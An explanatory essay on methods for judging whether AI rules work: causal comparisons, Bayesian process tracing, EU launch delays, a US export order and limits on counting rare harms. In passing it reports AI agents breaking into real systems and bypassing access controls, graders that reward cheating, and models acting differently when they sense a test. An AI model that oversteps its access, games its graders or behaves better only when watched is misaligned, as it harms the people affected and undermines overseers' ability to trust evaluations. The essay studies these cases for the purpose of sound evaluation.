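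Suppose vendors of hiring software advertised 100 compliance jobs a month before the postponement and 60 afterward, while developers of general-purpose models, whose deadlines did not change, went from 100 to 90. The estimated effect of the postponement is (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 advertised jobs a month. This would suggest that the original deadline had accounted for about 30 of the vendors' job advertisements a month. If the vendors' advertising had not fallen, they might have been hiring for other reasons or finishing preparations they had already paid for.

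The method works best if the postponement is a surprise, and this one wasn't. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, the Commission had proposed it the previous November. EU negotiators then reached a provisional agreement on May 7. Vendors could have slowed down at any point in those months, so an evaluator would need to test the November and May dates as well as July 27.

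Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards, and also mentions sustained pressure from industry. Without standards, vendors didn't know exactly what to prepare, which could have reduced their compliance hiring even if the deadline had stayed the same. The law firm also advised businesses to keep preparing, so a small response to the delay might mean only that vendors expected the duties to arrive eventually.

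California postponed a law with less warning. Its AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to offer tools for detecting AI-made content, was due to start in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a bill delaying it. An evaluator could check how many providers released such tools in January anyway. Those providers might still have been responding to the original deadline, because a provider with a finished tool has little reason to hold it back. Whether providers continued work they had barely begun by October would be better evidence of the deadline's effect, since they could still save most of the cost by waiting.

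## Can the record of a company's decision show what caused it?

If a law changes what companies do everywhere at once, an evaluator may have no comparison group. The evaluator can instead investigate a single decision, such as a company's choice to launch a model in Europe two months after launching it in the United States. In this method, which political scientists call process tracing, the evaluator lists the rival explanations for the decision, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for evidence that fits one of them better than the others.

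A late European launch has at least four plausible explanations.

| Explanation | Where the model should be late | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Places with strict rules or regulators, whatever their language | A regulator's decision, or a change in how the product uses data |
| Too little computing power | Less profitable markets, in Europe and elsewhere | New capacity |
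| Unfinished language support | Places where few customers use English | Finished translation and testing |
| A wish to put pressure on lawmakers | Places where a new rule is under debate | A concession, or nothing visible |

Much of the evidence will fit more than one row. If a model is released late in Germany but on time in Britain, the company could be waiting for a regulator or for a German translation. An evaluator can learn more from a model that is late in Ireland but on time in Japan, because Ireland is in the EU and its customers speak English.

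*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends comparing an explanation with specific rival explanations, rather than with the possibility that it is false. For example, a suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other candidate is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

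### Weighing what a company says

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an evaluator's mind. For two rival explanations, A and B:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The part in parentheses is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company publicly blames regulation for a delay, and that it would do so 80 percent of the time if regulation was the cause and 40 percent of the time if something else was. The ratio is 2, so an evaluator who began with even odds should now put the odds that regulation caused the delay at 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. Silence about regulation would have been more informative. It would occur 20 percent of the time if regulation was the cause and 60 percent of the time if something else was, so it would lower the probability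 from 50 percent to 25.

The evaluator then obtains an internal email, written before the announcement, in which a manager complains that lawyers are holding back the European launch until a regulator replies. Suppose such an email is ten times as likely if regulation was the cause as if it was not. The email alone would raise even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. Together with the public statement, it would raise them to 20 to 1, or 95 percent. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive only at a ratio of about 1,000, so this email is far from decisive.

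Multiplying the two ratios is right only if the statement adds evidence beyond the email. If the press office copied its explanation from the email, the statement would have been the same whichever explanation was true. The probability then stays at 91 percent. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise asking how surprising each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already in hand.

They also advise treating testimony as showing only that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. How likely a company is to blame regulation falsely depends on what it is hiding. The 40 percent in the example could be an average across two rival explanations, with a company short of computing power blaming regulation 10 percent of the time and a company trying to weaken a law doing so 70 percent of the time. The statement is eight times likelier if regulation caused the decision than if a computing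 shortage did, so it can help to rule out the shortage. But it is hardly likelier under regulation than under a lobbying campaign, so it is almost no help in ruling out lobbying.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these percentages are invented, and in real cases the analyst has to supply them. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the choice of numbers can matter. In their example, a researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy broke down. Nine, including a secret memo, favor one explanation, and three favor its rival. If the researcher starts with even odds and treats the memo as 50 times likelier under the explanation it favors, and each of the other pieces as 5 times likelier, the odds come to 156,250 to 1, or 99.999 percent certainty. A colleague who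 also starts with even odds, but uses ratios of 2 for the memo and 1.5 for each of the other pieces, gets about 15 to 1, or 94 percent certainty.

López and colleagues propose counting the pieces of evidence instead of judging their strength. Each explanation implies that most of the evidence anyone could find would favor it, and they calculate how likely a count of nine to three would be under each. Averaging over every possible share of favorable evidence gives odds of about 21 to 1 for the explanation with nine pieces. If they instead give the rival explanation the share that makes the count most likely, an even split, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that the favored explanation is correct is between 73 and 95 percent.

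This keeps an analyst from exaggerating the strength of a favorite document, but it works poorly for corporate decisions because a company can give the same account of a delay in a blog post, an interview and a letter to a minister, and a careless analyst would count it as three pieces of evidence. Fairfield and Charman are also cautious about the numbers, and think one of their main uses is to show exactly where two researchers disagree. If two evaluators differ over a late launch because one thinks the company would have blamed regulation even if it hadn't caused the delay, they at least know what to investigate next.

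### Late releases in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

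The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason in 68 instances. They tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. The headline of Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026) omits that qualification. Nine instances appeared to have other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three are in neither group. Since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, which add up to about 67, the 68 instances probably count many models twice, once for the EU and once for the UK. The 56 attributions may therefore reflect far fewer than 56 separate decisions.

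Public sources on why a launch was delayed often rely on the company's own explanation. Seed Daily reported that Meta said in 2024 it would keep a new Llama model out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The explanation is credible because Meta was in a dispute with European authorities over training on public data. But Meta also wanted the authorities to give way, which gave it a reason to emphasize the dispute. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies are slowing their launches to make a political point.

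If the only evidence for each of the 56 attributions were a company statement with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the odds had been even beforehand, about 37 of them would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, since regulators' own announcements and orders confirm some of the disputes. But because some attributions could still be wrong, 56 out of 68 shouldn't be read as a measured share.

Correctly naming a rule as the main cause of a delay can still overstate the rule's effect. Suppose a privacy review holds up a European launch for 60 days, but translation would have taken 45 days anyway. The review is the main cause because it determined the launch date, but without it the model would have launched only 15 days sooner. GovAI describes regulation as the primary cause, though not necessarily the only one. To estimate the effect of regulation on delays, an evaluator would also need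 to know when each company would otherwise have been ready to launch.

Whether a delay is harmful is a separate question from what caused it. According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb maintain that developers have to make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. If a company spends two months bringing a product into line with the law, the law may be working as legislators intended.

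### America as the comparison

GovAI measures delays against American release dates, using the United States as the counterfactual for Europe. This assumes that the companies would otherwise have launched everywhere on the same day. But all four are American, and a company may launch first at home because its staff, largest market and main language are there. The comparison also misses any effect of European law outside Europe, such as a company postponing a launch worldwide.

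The UK is a useful second comparison because it is an English-speaking foreign market with broadly the same data protection law as the EU. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the way the EU implements that law rather than the law itself, and notes that British authorities quickly decided that Meta could train a generative model on data it had collected itself. GovAI similarly attributes the gap between 11 and 7 percent to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Language could also account for some of the gap.

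The details of a release can help narrow down why it was delayed. The EU got the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 71 days after the United States, at a time when the model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' overall ability. Developers in the EU could build on the same model from the first day. An objection to the model's training data is therefore unlikely to explain the delay, because it would have applied to both versions. The cause was more likely something specific to the consumer product, such as how the app handled users' conversations or which languages it supported. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model, which is consistent with either of these two explanations.

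GovAI also found that image, audio and video features seem to face greater barriers than text features. Data protection law would produce this pattern, since pictures and recordings contain faces and voices. A shortage of computing power would too, because video takes more of it.

### Blaming the right law

Companies and commentators have linked delayed European releases to several laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) associated Apple's delays with the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law), OpenAI's with the AI Act, and Meta's with the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so the Act could have delayed OpenAI in 2024 only if the company was anticipating them.

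GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release, but noted that the duties applied for only ten months of the study and that nobody could enforce them until after it ended. The finding is still informative, because companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame an unpopular law and would probably have said so if the Act had been holding back many models. In the first five months of 2026, with the duties in force, every model the four companies released to the public in the United States also came out in the EU and the UK without delay. This evidence makes a large early effect unlikely, but enforcement could still cause delays.

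Delays had already been declining before then. If the companies made 30 releases in those five months and the delay rate had stayed at 11 percent, the chance of seeing no delays would have been only about 3 percent, so the decline is probably real. GovAI suggests that companies improved their compliance departments and had stronger commercial reasons to launch widely, and that regulators clarified how the rules apply to language models. If clearer rules were responsible, delays should have dropped soon after particular regulators' decisions, and first in those regulators' countries. If companies had become more experienced at compliance, their launches should have become faster in every foreign market, including those outside Europe. The average delay rate could also have fallen without any company changing its behavior, if Meta made a smaller share of the later releases.

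### An order that took two models offline

In other cases the cause is on record. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models because of the letter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1.

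As with Holland's light switch, the models went offline when the government's order began and came back when it ended. A technical fault or a change of commercial plan could in principle have caused this, but only if its timing matched the order's by coincidence. The government's account also agrees with the company's, although their interests differ. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported, and a senior official answered questions about the letter before a House committee.

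The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. An evaluator who counted only the users the order covered would miss the Americans who lost access because of it.

The episode therefore shows that the order changed the availability of two models, and for how long, but not whether it reduced any risk. Officials worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models. To show that 19 days without them made a difference, an evaluator would need to know whether those services were using the models, what they had planned, and whether another model would have worked just as well for them. The withdrawal could even have increased risk if some of the trusted organizations with access to Mythos were using it for defense.

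Any lasting benefit would more likely come from changes that Anthropic made to get the controls lifted, but accounts of those changes differ. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The official who testified said the order had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review would probably have produced written assessments of the danger by departments that had not made the decision.

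The order also makes the United States a less useful comparison for Europe. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If American restrictions hold a model back both at home and abroad, a count of European delays relative to the United States will not include that delay.

### Evidence from inside the company

The evidence that would best distinguish between explanations for a company's decision is usually private. A launch review, the internal check before a company releases a product, may list the remaining obstacles in each market. Early versions are the most useful. If the company already planned, before any contact with a regulator, to launch in Europe six weeks after the United States, the regulator's intervention did not cause that six-week delay, although the company may have taken the law into account when planning.

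Board minutes can show which reasons directors heard and what alternatives they considered. But companies write minutes knowing that a court may read them, so a brief reference to "regulatory uncertainty" is only slightly better evidence than a press release. Casual messages between engineers are often more revealing, though an engineer may not know why executives chose a release date.

Whistleblowers can describe conversations that nobody wrote down, such as a proposal to hold back a launch until lawmakers had voted. Some have a grievance or saw only part of the decision, so their testimony is more credible if it includes details that an evaluator can check against dated documents. In lawsuits, a court can force a company to hand over records it would not have published, including ones that contradict its public account. But people sue over unusual decisions, and lawyers request the records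 that help their case, which may have little to do with why a model was late.

Outsiders have few ways to obtain these records without a lawsuit or a leak. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in the country's AI rules. Without such records, an evaluator may be unable to tell a company that a regulator delayed from one that only said so because it was convenient.

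## Can anyone tell whether a harm was prevented?

Nobody has a record of an attack that didn't happen, whereas a company may have private records that explain a late launch. If California goes ten years without the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 is meant to prevent, the law might not be the reason, though supporters may credit it. Developers might have taken the same precautions anyway, their models might have been too weak to do such damage, nobody with the means to misuse them may have tried, or California might have been lucky.

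Ten years without a catastrophe do little to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a catastrophe would occur once every 50 years on average without the law, and the law halves that rate. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Even if the law made catastrophes impossible, the ratio would be 1.2.

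### What zero events can rule out

A run of zeros does put a ceiling on how common an event could be. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A model that passes 300 safety tests without a failure could therefore still fail 1 percent of the time. The same rule applies to years, so it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one a century.

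The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35). If a later model took no such action in 43 runs, the upper bound on its rate would be about 7 percent, which would be good evidence of improvement on that exercise. It would be much weaker evidence about other tasks, because all 43 runs would repeat the same exercise.

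The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases but no others as severe.

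Dividing 3 by 481 million gives an upper bound of about one further incident per 160 million transcripts, but only if the scan catches every incident. It caught all four known incidents, but four trials are too few for the same approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 percent on the miss rate. The true miss rate could be even higher, since incidents already found are probably easier to find than the rest.

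### Eleven years on each side

For harms that do occur, an evaluator can calculate how much data a study would need. Suppose a rule cuts serious AI incidents from four a year to two. The evaluator will compare equal periods before and after the rule, test at the 5 percent level, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (known as 80 percent power).

If the rule does nothing, each incident is equally likely to fall before or after it, so about 1/2 of them should come after. If the rule halves incidents, the expected share is 2/(4 + 2), or 1/3. With N incidents in total, the standard error of the share is:

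no effect: √(1/2 × 1/2 ÷ N) = 0.50/√N

incidents halved: √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ N) = 0.47/√N

The test reports an effect when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 1/2. To have an 80 percent chance of falling below that line, the expected share of 1/3 must lie another 0.84 standard errors beneath it:

1/2 − 1/3 = (1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.47)/√N = 1.375/√N

This gives √N = 8.25 and N = 68. One year before the rule and one year after it together produce six incidents, so the evaluator needs 68/6, or about 11, years of data on each side. That is roughly 22 years in total, more than five times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

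The same steps give very different answers for other rates:

| Incidents a year without the rule | Years needed on each side if the rule halves them | Years needed if it cuts them by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 450 | About 3,500 |
| 4 | 11 | 88 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

These figures are optimistic. They hold only if nothing else changes the rate, but the number of AI agents at work is growing quickly. An evaluator could correct for that growth with a comparison group, but that group's count also varies by chance. If it had four incidents a year throughout, the 11 years would become about 20. Incidents also tend to cluster, because one faulty test setup can cause several. If they always came in threes, the evaluator would need three times as long.

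### When better reporting looks like more harm

The calculation also takes for granted that the evaluator can count incidents. What anyone can actually count is:

recorded incidents = real incidents × share that someone discovers × share of those that become public

In a hypothetical example, 40 incidents occur in the year before a disclosure law. Companies discover a quarter of them and publish 40 percent of those, so the public record contains 4. The law halves the real number to 20, but companies now search harder, discover 62.5 percent and publish 80 percent of those. The public record now contains 10, so the law appears to have more than doubled incidents.

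OpenAI's disclosures show how much the record of incidents can depend on companies looking for them and publishing what they find. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In September it released six reports, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

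By October 16 the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Dating them by publication would place all 19 in the second half of the year, although most happened in May or June. Dating them by occurrence produces a peak in early summer followed by a decline. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which may have prevented some incidents. But the decline could also reflect delayed discovery. The four newest reports all concerned events in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. The company also extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so it was changing both the number of real incidents and the share it discovered at about the same time.

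People outside the company can wait even longer to learn of an incident. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. One of OpenAI's reports describes a model that got around the access controls of an unnamed government website in June and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An evaluator using both sources would have to decide whether they describe one incident or two.

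Public incident databases have the same problems. The OECD finds cases for its AI incidents monitor by searching news articles, and acknowledges that these cases are probably only a subset of all incidents. The monitor's count can therefore rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

Evaluators can reduce the bias by searching old and new records with the same method, and by counting only incidents that companies discovered within a fixed time of their occurring, such as 90 days. They can also estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody found. Suppose a company finds 10 incidents, an outside auditor searching independently finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The auditor found 40 percent of the company's incidents, so if it also found 40 percent of all incidents, there were about 20 in total. The estimate will be too low if both searches pick up the same easy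 cases.

### Measures that stand in for harm

Serious harm is rare and hard to count, so evaluators often measure a surrogate, an easier-to-observe outcome that they expect to be correlated with harm. Candidates in AI include a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), the number of near misses, and the time a company takes to patch a known flaw. A disclosure score is a weaker candidate because a company can publish more without becoming safer.

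Medical researchers learned to be careful with surrogates, which are measures used in place of the outcome that matters. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Two of these drugs suppressed the beats but killed patients in another way. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

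In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition that such a measure has to meet. It must predict harm, and anyone who knows its value must learn nothing more about harm from knowing whether the treatment was applied. For an AI rule:

P(harm | surrogate, rule) = P(harm | surrogate, no rule)

A surrogate measure can stand in for harm only if the rule's whole effect on harm passes through it. Companies can break this condition by optimizing for the measure. Suppose that before a rule, developers whose models resist 90 percent of a public set of jailbreaks each have 100 misuse incidents a year, and those whose models resist 99 percent each have 10. The rule then requires 99 percent. A developer at 90 percent trains its model on the public set and passes, but new jailbreaks work as well as ever and it still has 100 incidents a year. An evaluator relying on the surrogate would credit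 the rule with preventing 90 incidents a year at this developer, when it prevented none.

Time to patch is easy to manipulate, because a company can delay logging a flaw until a fix is nearly ready. A fall in reported near misses is ambiguous even if nobody manipulates the count, because it could mean that agents are behaving better or that staff have stopped reporting.

Training can produce the same failure inside a model. In the hospital data case, OpenAI used another model to grade the agent's work, and the grader did not consistently mark the unauthorized access as a problem. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating still rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. A model's score could then rise while its behavior gets worse.

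Tests of behavior can also mislead because a model may act differently when it detects a test. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. In a review of an earlier Anthropic model, METR (2026) had already warned that such awareness could weaken the results of alignment tests. If awareness is the explanation, conduct outside tests may not have improved.

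### Low risk, but for what reason?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

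This explanation is a counterfactual claim. It implies that if Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the same models, a catastrophe would still have been unlikely, and that the same safeguards on much more capable models might not have been enough. A simple model with invented numbers shows what follows for anyone evaluating a rule that requires safeguards:

risk = chance that a model attempts something catastrophic × chance that it is capable of it × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

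Let the chance of an attempt be 5 percent, and let safeguards stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

| | Weak model (0.1% capable) | Strong model (50% capable) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safeguards | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Risk with safeguards | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 80 |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 80 |

The safeguards halve the risk in both columns, but they prevent 500 times as much risk when the model is strong. If METR is right, a rule forcing Anthropic to adopt its current safeguards would have prevented very little catastrophic risk by July 2026. An evaluator who reported this accurately could still be wrong to recommend repealing the rule.

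The evidence behind METR's judgment is limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples left out of the public report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The claim about capabilities is uncertain too, since Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

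Reviewers can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a no. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

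Models' limited capabilities may not keep risk low for long. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Researchers can estimate whether a rule prevented harms that happen hundreds of times a year, such as AI-assisted fraud or unfair rejections by hiring software. At 400 incidents a year, a study could detect a halving within weeks. One objection is that large numbers remove only chance error. If a law changes how many victims report fraud, even a million records will precisely measure the change in reports rather than the change in fraud.

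Another objection is that data from ordinary years can miss most of the expected harm. Imagine 400 frauds a year that cost $10,000 each, for a total of $4 million, and a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. The disaster costs an average of $10 million a year, more than twice as much as the frauds, but most decades would pass without one. A rule that cut fraud in half might do nothing about the disaster, because the causes are different.

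A claim that a rule or commitment prevented a catastrophe has to rest on a model of how the catastrophe would happen and on expert judgment about each step. Some steps occur often enough to test, so the model is not pure speculation. For example, an evaluator can plant forbidden actions in an agent's records and see how many a monitor catches. In its 43 runs, AISI measured how often one AI model went beyond its instructions in one setting.

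Critics object that the steps may not be independent. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, together they miss 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but 10 percent if they miss the same ones. A model can also leave out the route by which the catastrophe would happen. It also depends on an assumption about what people would have done without the rule, as did the simulation behind the estimate that lockdowns averted 3.1 million deaths.

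Expert judgment can draw on evidence that no formula includes, but outsiders may be unable to check it. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. An evaluator can score experts on questions that will be answered soon, such as how many incidents a company will disclose next quarter. Someone who does well on those questions may still judge catastrophes poorly, and there are no past AI catastrophes on which to test them.

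## How do disputed estimates get used in politics?

Politicians and campaigners can easily overstate an estimate that depends on assumptions or private evidence. Both sides of the lockdown debate overstated such estimates, and people arguing about AI rules have begun to do the same.

### "The Johns Hopkins study"

In January 2022 Herby, Jonung and Hanke posted their meta-analysis of lockdowns on a Johns Hopkins University website as a working paper, before any peer review. Their best-known estimate was that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States reduced Covid deaths by 0.2 percent. News outlets called it a "Johns Hopkins study", although only Hanke worked there and the university had not endorsed it. Science Feedback's *Claims that a “Johns Hopkins study” showed lockdowns are ineffective* reports that people reacted to or shared Fox News and Daily Mail articles about the paper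 more than 130,000 times, and that the commentator Tomi Lahren called lockdowns "useless" in a popular video. According to FactCheck.org's *What We’ve Learned About So-Called ‘Lockdowns’ and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Fox News accused other media of ignoring the paper, and the former vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin asked whether lockdowns had been about "power" rather than "safety".

The paper estimated that an average lockdown reduced deaths by 0.2 percent compared with official advice alone, but some headlines gave that figure as the total benefit of lockdowns, school closures and limits on gatherings. The paper also estimated that closing nonessential businesses reduced deaths by 10.6 percent and that mask rules reduced them by 21.2 percent, though the mask estimate came from only two studies.

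The most damaging criticism of the paper's methods concerned the study of same-day policy that accounted for most of the 0.2 percent estimate. Chernozhukov and two other economists reviewed that study at FactCheck.org's request. Hanke replied that removing it would raise the estimate to 3.5 percent, a figure the paper had given in a footnote, without changing the overall conclusion. A reduction of 3.5 percent is still small, but it is more than 17 times the figure people had been sharing. Hanke also defended leaving out models of disease transmission, because he thought most pandemic models relied on assumptions rather than observations.

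Experts disagreed about the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a preprint looking at the impact of lockdowns*. Neil Ferguson, Seth Flaxman and Samir Bhatt criticized it, but the economist David Paton thought it was good quality and saw nothing controversial in excluding transmission models. He added that two of the studies of stay-at-home orders counted deaths that came too soon after the orders to have been affected by them. Without those studies, he argued, the estimated benefit would have been even smaller.

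Science Feedback criticized the authors, pointing out that all three were economists without expertise in epidemiology and that at least two had publicly opposed or questioned lockdowns, with Hanke comparing them to fascism. It suggested that these beliefs had influenced the paper. That is a good reason to check the paper's judgment calls, such as which studies to exclude, but it is not evidence of an error. Comparing deaths with same-day policy would be a mistake whatever the authors believed about lockdowns.

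The critics had a stake in the dispute too. The meta-analysis excluded the study that credited government measures with preventing 3.1 million deaths, and Ferguson, Flaxman and Bhatt had all worked on that study. Flaxman mentioned this in his comments and Bhatt declared it as an interest, but the Science Media Centre lists no declaration from Ferguson.

### Twenty-three thousand deaths

Supporters of lockdowns also have a disputed estimate. England locked down on March 23, 2020, and in November 2025 Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the government should have acted a week earlier. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, "modelling shows" that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. The headline of RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) leaves out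 the modelling and presents the deaths as fact, although the article mentions the model.

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* traces the estimate, a 48 percent reduction in first-wave deaths, to Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. It reports that Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact. The Spectator Australia's *Covid report* (2025) went further, saying that modeling "doesn't establish anything". That objection would rule out every estimate of deaths under a policy that never happened, including those in the meta-analysis, because all of them require a model.

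UnHerd (2025) called the Inquiry's 48 percent estimate "simply not credible", partly because a meta-analysis had found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But that average is the effect of lockdowns relative to milder policies, while the Inquiry compared an early lockdown with a late one. If the 3 percent figure comes from Herby and colleagues, whose later versions give 3.2 percent, it is a poor guide to timing because they excluded studies of timing alone.

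If a lockdown stops an epidemic from growing, the deaths that follow are roughly proportional to the number of people infected when it starts. Locking down a week earlier would therefore reduce deaths by 48 percent if infections grew 1.9-fold during that week (1 ÷ 0.52). This is plausible, since infections in Britain had been doubling every few days earlier in March. But the government had begun advising people to avoid contact on March 16, and many were already staying at home, so the dispute is again about what people would have done voluntarily. The statistician Simon Wood estimated in 2021 that fatal infections were probably already declining before March 23. If he is right, an earlier order would have prevented far fewer than 23,000 deaths, unless it had also made people cautious sooner.

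### From "no measurable difference" to "no effect"

Researchers sometimes overstate their own findings. In the abstract of their study of AI content in American campaigns, Gueorguieva and colleagues write that candidates in states with AI election laws "do not produce measurably less" of it than candidates elsewhere. But in a table summarizing the results, they write that federal candidates use less when regulated and that there is "no effect" in state or municipal races. A supporter of the laws could accurately quote the table, and an opponent could accurately quote the abstract.

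The words "no effect" are the larger mistake. The state estimate was close to the federal one but less certain, and the municipal estimate came from only 144 candidates. To show that a law had no important effect, researchers have to decide which effects are too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that range. Suppose a legislator would not care about a change of less than a tenth in the average candidate's AI score. The study's margin of error for all candidates is about seven times as wide as that range, so it can't show that the laws made no important difference.

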